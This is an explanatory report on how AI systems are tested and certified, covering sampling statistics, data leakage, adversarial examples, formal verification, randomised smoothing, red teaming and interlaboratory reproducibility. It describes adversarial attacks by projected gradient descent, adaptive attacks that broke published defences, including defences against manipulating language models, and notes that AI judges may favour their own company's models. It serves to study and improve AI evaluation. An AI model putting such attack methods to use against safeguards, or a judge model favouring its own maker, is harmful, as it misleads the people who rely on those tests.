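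For certification, Nessler and colleagues have the better argument, because a valid test would reveal such distortions whatever their cause. However, the test needs enough cases from each affected group. For small groups there may be too few, in which case examining the training data can give a useful warning.

Chat assistants are harder to test this way. Nessler and colleagues think a tester can sample typical first prompts and measure how good the answers are. But a user who dislikes an answer can keep rephrasing the prompt until the assistant gives the desired output. The later prompts depend on the earlier answers and on what the user wants, so a score on randomly sampled prompts doesn't predict what a determined user can get the assistant to produce.

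### Data leakage

Even a random sample can give a misleading score if information about it has reached the training process, a problem called data leakage. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate it with a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, published by Rajpurkar in 2017. The dataset had 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, or between three and four per patient on average. For the first version of the work, the researchers randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and 20% to validation.

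As a result, many patients had images in both sets. If a patient had four images and one was in the validation set, there was a 99% chance that at least one of the others was in the training set. The model could predict the diagnosis by recognising features of individual patients, which does not work for new patients. Later versions kept each patient's images in the same set, and Schweighofer and colleagues report that performance was worse.

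Leakage has many other causes:

- The dataset contains duplicates, or frames from the same video end up on both sides of the split.
- An input records something that people only learn after the event the model is supposed to predict.
- The developers split a time series at random, so the model trains on data from after the period it has to predict.
- The developers select or rescale features using the whole dataset before they split it.

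Assessors can limit leakage by controlling access to the test data. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) proposes that a certification team keep part of the data from every collection campaign and release only the rest to the engineers. The engineers later hand over the finished model, and the team runs it on the withheld data. In the paper's example, the test set held 3,488 real images, about 10% of the total.

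Withholding test data prevents engineers from tuning a model to the test, but it doesn't remove flaws shared by the whole dataset. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a model that identifies birds by their calls. If the recordings of each species come from a different source with its own audio format, the model may learn the formats instead of the calls. It would then score well on the withheld recordings too, because they have the same flaw.

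New data from real use can expose such a model. TÜV AUSTRIA's first catalogue, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), therefore required a field test with entirely new data in addition to the usual test set. Nessler and colleagues go further and reject fixed test sets for certification. They argue that once a commercially important test set exists, nobody can rule out that information from it will leak into training.

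### Testing against a pass mark

Even with a clean random sample, a system can score above the pass mark by luck. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a classifier must be more than 90% accurate, and it gets 94 of 100 test cases right. To see whether this is enough, the tester assumes that the true accuracy is only 90% and computes the probability of a score at least this good:

P(X ≥ 94) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(100−k), summed from k = 94 to 100, ≈ 0.117

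C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 answers are correct. A classifier that just fails to meet the requirement would score 94 or more in about 12% of tests. Testers usually accept at most a 5% risk of passing such a classifier, known as the significance level α, so a score of 94 out of 100 fails. With 188 correct answers out of 200, the share is still 94%, but the probability falls to 3.2% and the classifier passes. This procedure is called the binomial test.

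A good system can fail the test. With 100 cases, passing requires 96 correct answers, and a classifier whose true accuracy is 94% will pass only about 28% of the time. With 200 cases, its chance of passing is a little under 60%. A small test therefore mostly harms the makers of good systems, so they have a reason to pay for a larger one.

Systems whose accuracy is close to the pass mark need very large tests. The network for cats and dogs has a true accuracy of 90.7% in Germany, so the maker's promise of 90% is correct. But to have an 80% chance of proving it at the 5% significance level, the maker would need more than 10,000 test pictures.

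### Failure-free tests and stopping rules

When errors have to be very rare, a tester can ask how many cases in a row the system must get right. If the error rate is p, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to α and solving for n gives:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence (α = 0.05) that a system errs less than once in 1,000 cases (p = 0.001) requires 2,995 test cases (n) with no errors. Dividing 3 by the permitted error rate gives a quick approximation of n.

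In the brake disc example, the network was allowed to miss at most 0.2% of cracked discs. To show that it meets this limit, it would have to detect 1,497 cracked discs without a miss. The factory makes 50 cracked discs a day, so collecting enough would take 30 days, and the tester would also have to be sure which discs are cracked. With a second check later on the production line, the limit was 2%, and 149 cracked discs, or three days' worth, would be enough.

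Failure-free tests need the fewest cases but are hard on good systems. A system with half the permitted error rate would get through all 2,995 cases only about 22% of the time. Wiesbrock's stopping rule avoids this by fixing the risk of both possible mistakes in advance:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the highest permitted failure rate and p is the system's expected failure rate, which Wiesbrock suggests setting to half of p₀. α is the risk of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, and β is the risk of accepting one that only just fails the requirement. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for a risk of 5%.

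For a permitted error rate of one in 1,000 and 5% for both risks, the tester needs about 31,500 cases, and the system may make up to 22 errors. That is more than ten times as many cases as the failure-free test needs, but a system with half the permitted error rate passes about 95% of the time. Readers have to check which risk a report calls α, because in the TÜV AUSTRIA test it is the risk of accepting an inadequate system.

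The tester also has to set the number of test cases before testing starts. Someone who keeps adding cases and stops as soon as the result looks good will pass inadequate systems far more often than the stated 5%.

### Several requirements at once

Most systems have to meet more than one requirement, and each additional test is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a system falls just short of each of 20 requirements, and the tester checks each one at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

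Schweighofer and colleagues recommend controlling this overall error rate. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each has to meet a level of 0.25% instead of 5%. A failure-free test for one error in 1,000 would then need 5,989 cases, twice as many as at the 5% level. They note that the correction can become too strict when there are many tests.

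How much it matters to correct for the number of tests depends on what the certificate states. If it lists the requirements that a system has passed, a reader may well rely on one that the system passed by luck. If the assessor certifies only systems that pass every test, the risk of a wrong certificate stays at 5% even without a correction, because a system that misses a requirement still has to pass the test for that requirement. But this rule can reject good systems. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 36% chance of passing all of them.

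A maker who submits 20 slightly different inadequate models, each with a 5% chance of passing, has about a 64% chance of getting at least one certified. An assessor therefore needs to know how many versions the maker has already tried.

### The limits for rare harms

Testing for very rare failures requires an impractical number of cases. By the failure-free formula, showing that a system meets Wiesbrock's limit of one missed person in 100 million would take about 300 million encounters with people on the tracks, and about another 300 million for each further group that needs separate proof.

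The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. At that rate, the failure-free formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

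That is the minimum, as it assumes that no one dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to demonstrate a 20% improvement on human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without failure to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
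| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the first distance, having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. This doesn't mean its cars have nearly passed the RAND test, because the formula requires miles without any deaths, and Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The benchmarks also differ, because RAND's covers all American roads, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities and leaves out freeways.

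The evidence is much stronger for more common harms. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Detecting differences this large takes far fewer miles than detecting a 20% improvement. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

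These figures apply only to the domain in which the cars drove. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand.

The figures also come from cars already carrying passengers, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to allow the service. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. They recommended adding simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with regulation that changes as evidence comes in, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

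## Searching for failures and proving their absence

Testing a system on a random sample of inputs shows how often it errs but seldom reveals very rare failures. Testers therefore also search for failures, for example by altering inputs until the system fails. For some neural networks, they can prove mathematically that certain failures cannot occur.

### The oracle problem

A tester can only count a failure after recognising it. A person can spot scratched paint by looking at the part. The only sure way to find a fine crack in a brake disc may be to cut the disc open, so every test case destroys a disc. If a network predicts how long a bearing will last, nobody knows the right answer until the bearing wears out. Software testers call a means of checking whether an output is correct a test oracle, and they call the lack of a practical one the oracle problem.

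Metamorphic testing can find errors without labelled data by comparing a system's outputs for related inputs. For example, slightly brightening a photograph must not change a scratch detector's verdict. Suppose a tester takes 10,000 unlabelled photographs from a production line, makes a slightly brighter copy of each and runs the detector on both versions, and the verdicts differ for 150 parts. Brightening doesn't add or remove a scratch, so one verdict in each of these pairs must be wrong, and the tester has found 150 errors without anyone inspecting the parts.

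The test misses errors that occur in both versions of an image. For example, a detector that passes every part satisfies the relation. The relation can also be false, since strong brightening may make a pale scratch invisible. Testers therefore need some knowledge of the right answers to decide how much brightening is acceptable.

Other relations allow the output to change, but only in one direction. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, which ISO (2025) circulated for comment, gives an example for software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. If a tester adds a positive phrase to the end of a text, the software's confidence that the text is positive should not fall by more than a set amount.

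Wiesbrock objects that metamorphic testing, like combinatorial testing, ignores the statistical nature of AI. The 150 errors do not show how often the detector will be wrong in the factory.

Testers can also compare several systems. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a program that alters an image until networks trained for the same task disagree about it, which means at least one is wrong. This method misses errors that all the networks share.

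### Coverage

Any search for failures needs a stopping point. In conventional software, programmers often decide when to stop by measuring statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run at least once. If coverage is 60%, the tests cannot have revealed a fault in the other 40%.

This measure is useless for a neural network, because the same multiplications and additions run for every photograph. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, ten random inputs were enough to reach 100% code coverage in every network. The program therefore used neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

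NC = (number of neurons with output above t for some test input) / (number of all neurons)

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a network of six neurons to show how coverage depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0, a test covers four neurons, or 67%. With a threshold of 0.75, the same test covers only one, or 17%.

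*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that unusual behaviour could still be found after neuron coverage had reached 100%. It also cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost all the neurons. Neuron coverage had at first seemed more demanding than code coverage, because ten random inputs never covered more than 34% of the neurons.

The comparison with program code has a deeper flaw. Running every statement in a program is a sensible goal because a faulty statement takes effect when it runs. But a single neuron usually isn't faulty, and a wrong output results from the combined values of many neurons. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) made a similar argument and found that inputs that fool a network are spread throughout the space that such criteria divide up.

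Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage leads to better tests. They modified two standard methods for fooling networks so that the altered images would also activate more neurons. They then generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images for eight networks, which handled handwritten digits, small photographs or road scenes. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

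The defects in this experiment were successful attacks, so it provides weaker evidence about ordinary errors, but later work supports its conclusion. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults found and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of faults. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that searches guided by coverage are less effective than direct attacks.

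Researchers have also tried to improve the measure. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed a measure based on how much neurons' outputs vary, separately and together, and reported that it correlates strongly with the tests' ability to reveal faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showed that adding tests can lower this measure. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

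The measure's inventors avoided such drops by counting only tests that raise the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 62.5 if the small outputs come first and 100 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. If a certificate required a minimum value, a maker could raise the score by rearranging the tests.

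*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that, in language models, inputs that cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Coverage was better at measuring variety. It behaved as expected in 26 of 33 configurations when the test inputs became more diverse, and in 30 of 33 when they came from more categories. Testers can therefore treat low coverage as a sign that their inputs are too similar, but high coverage is no reason to stop testing. Stopping rules based on random sampling are much better justified.

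### Three kinds of robustness

Testers have to separate at least three kinds of circumstance in which a system should keep up its performance, because they need different tests:

| Robustness to | Example with the scratch detector | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disturbances | Dust settles on the lens | Compare error rates with and without dust |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The factory starts painting parts green | Measure the error rate on green parts, or how often the system passes them to a person |
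| Deliberately altered inputs | A supplier marks bad parts so that the detector accepts them | Search for markings that change the verdict |

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 classifies conditions slightly differently, by whether they fall inside or outside the intended domain, and counts deliberate alterations as inside. Its example is a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Background voices are a disturbance inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing with Austrian speakers shows users what would happen if they used the product in Austria, but doesn't make it suitable for use there.

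One of the draft's methods is to measure performance under normal and altered conditions and compare the drop with a limit set beforehand. This method also needs a minimum performance requirement, because a poor detector may show only a small drop, such as from 60% accuracy to 59% when the lens is dusty.

Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another. Random noise alters thousands of pixels, but their effects on the output mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses changes that all push the output in the same direction.

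### Why passing a set of attacks proves little

Researchers call an input that someone has altered to fool a model an adversarial example. A common way to make one is to run the logic of training in reverse. Instead of adjusting the weights to reduce the error, the attacker adjusts the pixels to increase it:

find the change δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

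As in the risk formula, L is the penalty for the network's answer when the right verdict is y. In projected gradient descent, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the penalty, takes a small step in that direction and cuts back any change that exceeds ε. After many such steps, the network's verdict may be wrong even though a person sees no difference in the image.

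If an attack works on 3% of photographs, at least 3% are vulnerable. The true share may be much higher, because the search can fail where a better one would succeed. Some defences make the search more likely to fail by disturbing the calculation that guides it, without removing the changes that fool the system. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that seven of nine recently published defences relied on this effect. They adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

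The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 measures adversarial robustness by the rate of wrong outputs when inputs are changed by up to a fixed amount, and lists projected gradient descent as one method for producing the changes. A tester could meet this description by running only a standard attack and still miss most weaknesses. For certification, the tester should know how the defence works and be free to design an attack against it.

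### Proving local robustness

A proof can cover every possible attack of a certain kind. A network f is locally robust at a photograph x, within a distance ε, if:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files usually store these values in steps from 0 to 255, so ε = 1/255 allows each value to move one step up or down. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With three options for each, the number of permitted images has 1,466 digits, far too many to test one by one.

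Verification programs instead calculate with ranges. Suppose a tiny network reads two pixel values, a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, and rejects the part if 2a − b is greater than 0.4. The lowest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. This proves, without running the network on any image, that it rejects the part for every permitted image.

In larger networks, the ranges often become too wide. If two neurons always output the same value a, their difference is zero. But a program that tracks only the range of each neuron, 0.4 to 0.6, will compute a difference between −0.2 and 0.2. It can split the range of a in half and examine each part separately, which halves the uncertainty but doubles the work. According to ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers such formal methods, the outcome can be a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion (ISO, 2023).

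A proof of local robustness leaves several things open:

- It does not show that the verdict is right. A detector that passes every part is perfectly robust.
- It covers one photograph and its close neighbours. For tomorrow's photographs, the tester can only estimate the share at which the network will be robust, which again takes a random sample.
- It covers only the stated changes. Dust, a new lamp or a slightly rotated part can change many pixels by much more than ε.
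- It usually concerns an idealised calculation with exact numbers, while real computers round. Very close to the boundary between two verdicts, rounding can change the result.

### How far verification has come

An annual competition tests what verification programs can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 programs. The regular track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams for that earlier year. Each problem consisted of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit.

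The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it accounted for only 18 problems. The set devoted to vision transformers, which use the same basic design as today's language models, contained two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their creators kept them small because transformers are hard to verify, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Chat assistants have billions of parameters, and nobody has defined a harmful answer precisely enough for a verification program to use.

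The 94% also depends on which problems the organisers included. Participants proposed many of them and voted on which belonged in the regular track. One team used α,β-CROWN to try to verify six image classifiers trained to be robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images overall, and on 14% of images for the network with the most timeouts.

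Verification programs can be wrong. α,β-CROWN had one result marked as incorrect, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. These figures include cases where a program reported a counterexample but did not supply one. The organisers generally didn't know the right answers in advance. When programs disagreed, the organisers accepted a counterexample only if it worked when they ran the network on it. A false proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other program found a counterexample.

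Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for programs to output proofs that others can check. Such proofs would greatly help certification, because an assessor could check them instead of trusting the program that produced them.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for larger networks because it needs only their outputs. The system adds random noise to a photograph, runs the network on many noisy copies and returns the most frequent verdict. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this verdict cannot change within a certain distance of the photograph, the certified radius:

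R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. p is the probability that the network gives the most frequent verdict for a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. If p is only 0.9, the radius shrinks to 0.64.

The formula follows from a worst case. If an attacker moves the photograph by a distance d, the noisy copies move with it, but most of them still fall in the same region. The probability of the original verdict cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 can lower it from 0.99 to 0.91 at worst. The attacker would have to move the photograph by 1.16 before the probability could fall to one half, where another verdict could win.

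Distance here means the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. On the small image with 3,072 values, a radius of 1.16 lets an attacker change every value by about five of the 255 steps. On a photograph with 150,000 values, the same radius allows a change of less than one step per value. An attacker who changes only a few pixels can change each of them by much more.

The tester has to estimate p from noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, unlike a formal proof. If every copy gets the same verdict, it takes 688 copies to show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. With 10,000 unanimous copies the radius rises to 1.60, and with 100,000 it rises to 1.91.

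Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides fine scratches, so the verdicts become less accurate. The certified radius applies only to the system that takes the majority vote, so it no longer holds if a factory saves time by running the network once on each original photograph.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, people or other AI systems act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. Testers often use it for chat assistants, where a random sample of prompts reveals little about what a determined user can make the assistant do.

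Whether testing finds a failure depends heavily on the tester. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets an assistant to give dangerous instructions. A team that makes 100 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of finding the problem, while a team that makes 3,000 has a 95% chance. A third team testing the same assistant may know a trick that works one time in ten and find the problem within an hour.

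In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences meant to stop users or hidden instructions from manipulating language models. Most of the original developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whoever finds it, but a failed search is little evidence that none exists unless the report states the testers' skills, working time and access to the system, the number of attempts, and what counted as success. Even then, the share of successful attempts does not measure how often the system fails in ordinary use.

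Comparisons between products are also difficult. If one team finds five weaknesses in one assistant and another team finds ten in a different assistant, the second team may be better at finding them. Giving both products to the same team helps, but the team may use what it learns from the first on the second. An assessor could require a fixed list of attacks to make results comparable, but developers would soon train their systems to resist those attacks.

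### The state of the standards

ISO and IEC are writing two series of documents on these methods. The 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, and its first part, ISO (2021), gives an overview of existing methods. The 42119 series covers the testing of AI more broadly. Its second part, ISO (2025), explains how to apply existing software testing standards to AI and how to choose test methods according to risk. ISO (2026) lists the third part, on verification and validation, as a draft.

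| Document | Subject | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness assessment | Published in March 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods | Published in August 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft, voting closed by June |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation | Draft |
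| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Registered project, begun in April 2025 |

ISO still lists part 3 of the robustness series as under development. The December 2025 draft requires organisations to set a threshold before each assessment and justify it, but lets them choose the value. It also describes ways to estimate how small a change could alter a verdict, and advises using them only to compare models, not as absolute evidence of robustness.

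The document on red teaming is the least advanced. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. ISO plans for it to cover terminology, the choice of objectives and attack routes, and how to carry out and report an assessment. ISO also plans a further part, on systems that generate text from prompts, which is to build on this document and treat red teaming as one method for assessing quality, including safety.

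## Why test results vary and what makes them reproducible

A test method is of little use to a certifier if two laboratories can follow it and get very different results. Measurement science has standard ways to estimate how much results may differ, and testers can apply most of them to AI.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

ISO 5725, a series of standards on the accuracy of measurement methods, defines repeatability and reproducibility. *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties* (2018) explains these definitions for laboratories that tested porous materials. Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same operator repeats a test on identical items, in the same laboratory, with the same equipment and within a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement between results when different laboratories, with their own operators and equipment,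 use the same method on identical items.

To measure both, an organiser sends identical items to several laboratories, and each laboratory repeats the test several times. The scatter within laboratories gives the repeatability standard deviation, s_r. The laboratories' averages usually differ by more than this scatter can explain, which gives the between-laboratory standard deviation, s_L. The reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, combines the two:

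s_R = √(s_L² + s_r²)

Suppose several laboratories measure the accuracy of the same chat assistant, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between repeated runs in one laboratory (s_r) and 2 points between laboratories (s_L). The combined standard deviation, s_R, is then √(4 + 1), or 2.24 points. The difference between two laboratories' results has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.24 = 3.16 points, and 95% of such differences are smaller than 1.96 × 3.16, or about 6 points. One laboratory can therefore report 88% and another 94% without contradiction. More repetition in one laboratory hardly helps, because averaging 100 runs would cut the variation between runs from 1 point to 0.1 but leave the 2 points between laboratories unchanged.

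If the assistant would average 88% across all laboratories, it still has about a 19% chance of reaching a 90% pass mark at any one of them. A maker who has it tested at three laboratories has a 46% chance of at least one pass.

The formulas assume that the scatter is about the same in every laboratory. That assumption fails for results such as "crack found" or "crack missed", because their variance, p(1 − p), depends on the detection rate p. *A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods* (2020) therefore uses a beta-binomial model, in which each laboratory can have its own rate.

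People also use "reproducibility" in other ways. Quality engineers who do "Gauge R&R" studies mean only the between-laboratory part, according to *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026), so they would report 2 points in the example instead of 2.24. Machine-learning researchers often call a result reproducible if somebody else can run the published code on the published data and get the same number. This checks the computation but repeats any mistake in the code. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) instead applied the definitions from measurement science directly to machine learning.

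Retraining a model is different again, because it produces a new test item, like a helmet from another mould.

### Chance in training and computing

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 image classifiers that differed only in these random choices. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and about 2.4 points on pixelated ones. So two models with the same score on the standard test can behave quite differently under other conditions, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

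Even a finished model can give different answers to the same prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the operator sets the "temperature" to zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines sent a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

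Rounding can make a model respond differently to the same prompt. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1000, because it rounds 1004 down each time. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1008, which it rounds up to 1010. Servers process several users' prompts together in a batch, and to save time they split up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The result therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the server. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and that token influences everything the model writes afterwards.

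Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The new operations were slower, and in a trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Other hardware or another software version can still change the text, so the method improves repeatability more than reproducibility. A laboratory that uses it also sees only one of the texts that ordinary users might get.

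### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI, and these institutes have tested the same models together to learn why results differ. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The scores differed even though all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples.

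The teams then shared their code and logs. They traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in their limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which reduces the standard deviation of the three results from 3.4 points to 0.9. The smaller figure applies to laboratories that have read one another's code. Certifiers would normally share only a written method, so the larger figure is more relevant to them, although three results are too few for a good estimate.

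On a reading test called SQuAD2.0, the British team measured a score of 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and tuned detailed instructions to the test. Neither approach was a mistake, but a model's score with ordinary instructions and its best possible score are different quantities, so a test method has to specify how much help the instructions may give.

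A second exercise, in early 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. As Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models on hacking puzzles, normally ten times each, and changed one setting at a time:

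| Change | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| From the Intercode puzzles to the harder Cybench ones | 67.5% → 10.5% | 56.5% → 8.2% |
| Two other prompts (Intercode) | 67.5% → 62.0% and 62.8% | 56.5% → 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 | Intercode score fell by about 39% | Little effect |
| Twice as many tokens allowed | Almost no further successes | Not tested on Cybench |

The researchers' statistical model found no significant effect of the prompt. But the margins of error were wide, and a drop of five points could decide whether a system reaches a pass mark. Model F also had settings that excluded improbable tokens, which may be why temperature affected it less. (The report's list of key findings has the two models the wrong way round on this point.)

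On about half of the Intercode puzzles, an agent succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Uncertainty in the results fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Some failures had nothing to do with the agents' abilities. One prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

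Laboratories in other fields regularly compare results. *Proficiency Testing*, from the Dutch metrology institute VSL, explains that internal audits alone cannot detect systematic deviations that develop over time. ISO/IEC 17025 therefore requires laboratories to take part in proficiency tests or other interlaboratory comparisons. In a proficiency test, an organiser judges each laboratory's results against criteria set beforehand.

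The joint exercises come closest to this for AI, but their purpose was to improve the institutes' methods. The institutes helped one another correct errors, and no one graded them. In the part of the third exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests for all the institutes, while the others translated tasks and labelled the results. Comparing the institutes' results could therefore reveal disagreements over labels but not differences in how laboratories run a test.

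### Graders who disagree

Many tasks for language models have no single right answer, so laboratories often use another language model as a judge. In the tests on fraud and leaks, Seah and colleagues compared two such judges with people in nine languages. Depending on the language, one judge's verdict differed from the human one in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other's in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the people. For example, they classified a task as harmless when a user told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts.

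The human verdicts were not entirely reliable either, because annotators disagreed about whether some tasks were harmful, such as sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

A judge can be highly repeatable and still disagree with other ways of scoring. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared graders on 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, a test for customer-service agents. When the judge assessed the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's built-in scoring in only 56.2% of episodes, a disagreement that a laboratory would miss if it checked only the judge's consistency.

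The choice of judge matters much less for some tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) regraded nine models' answers to cybersecurity questions with a second judge. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points, probably because many of these questions have short, fixed answers that leave the judge little to decide. Medical advice is harder to grade. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used three judges to compare medical answers with copies containing deliberate errors. All three agreed on whether the original was better, worse or equal in only about 38% of cases.

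Some evidence suggests that AI judges favour models from their own company. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that the ranking of models changed when the researchers scored each model without the judge from its own company. The estimated advantage for GPT-5.5 was about 10 percentage points, but the margin of error included zero.

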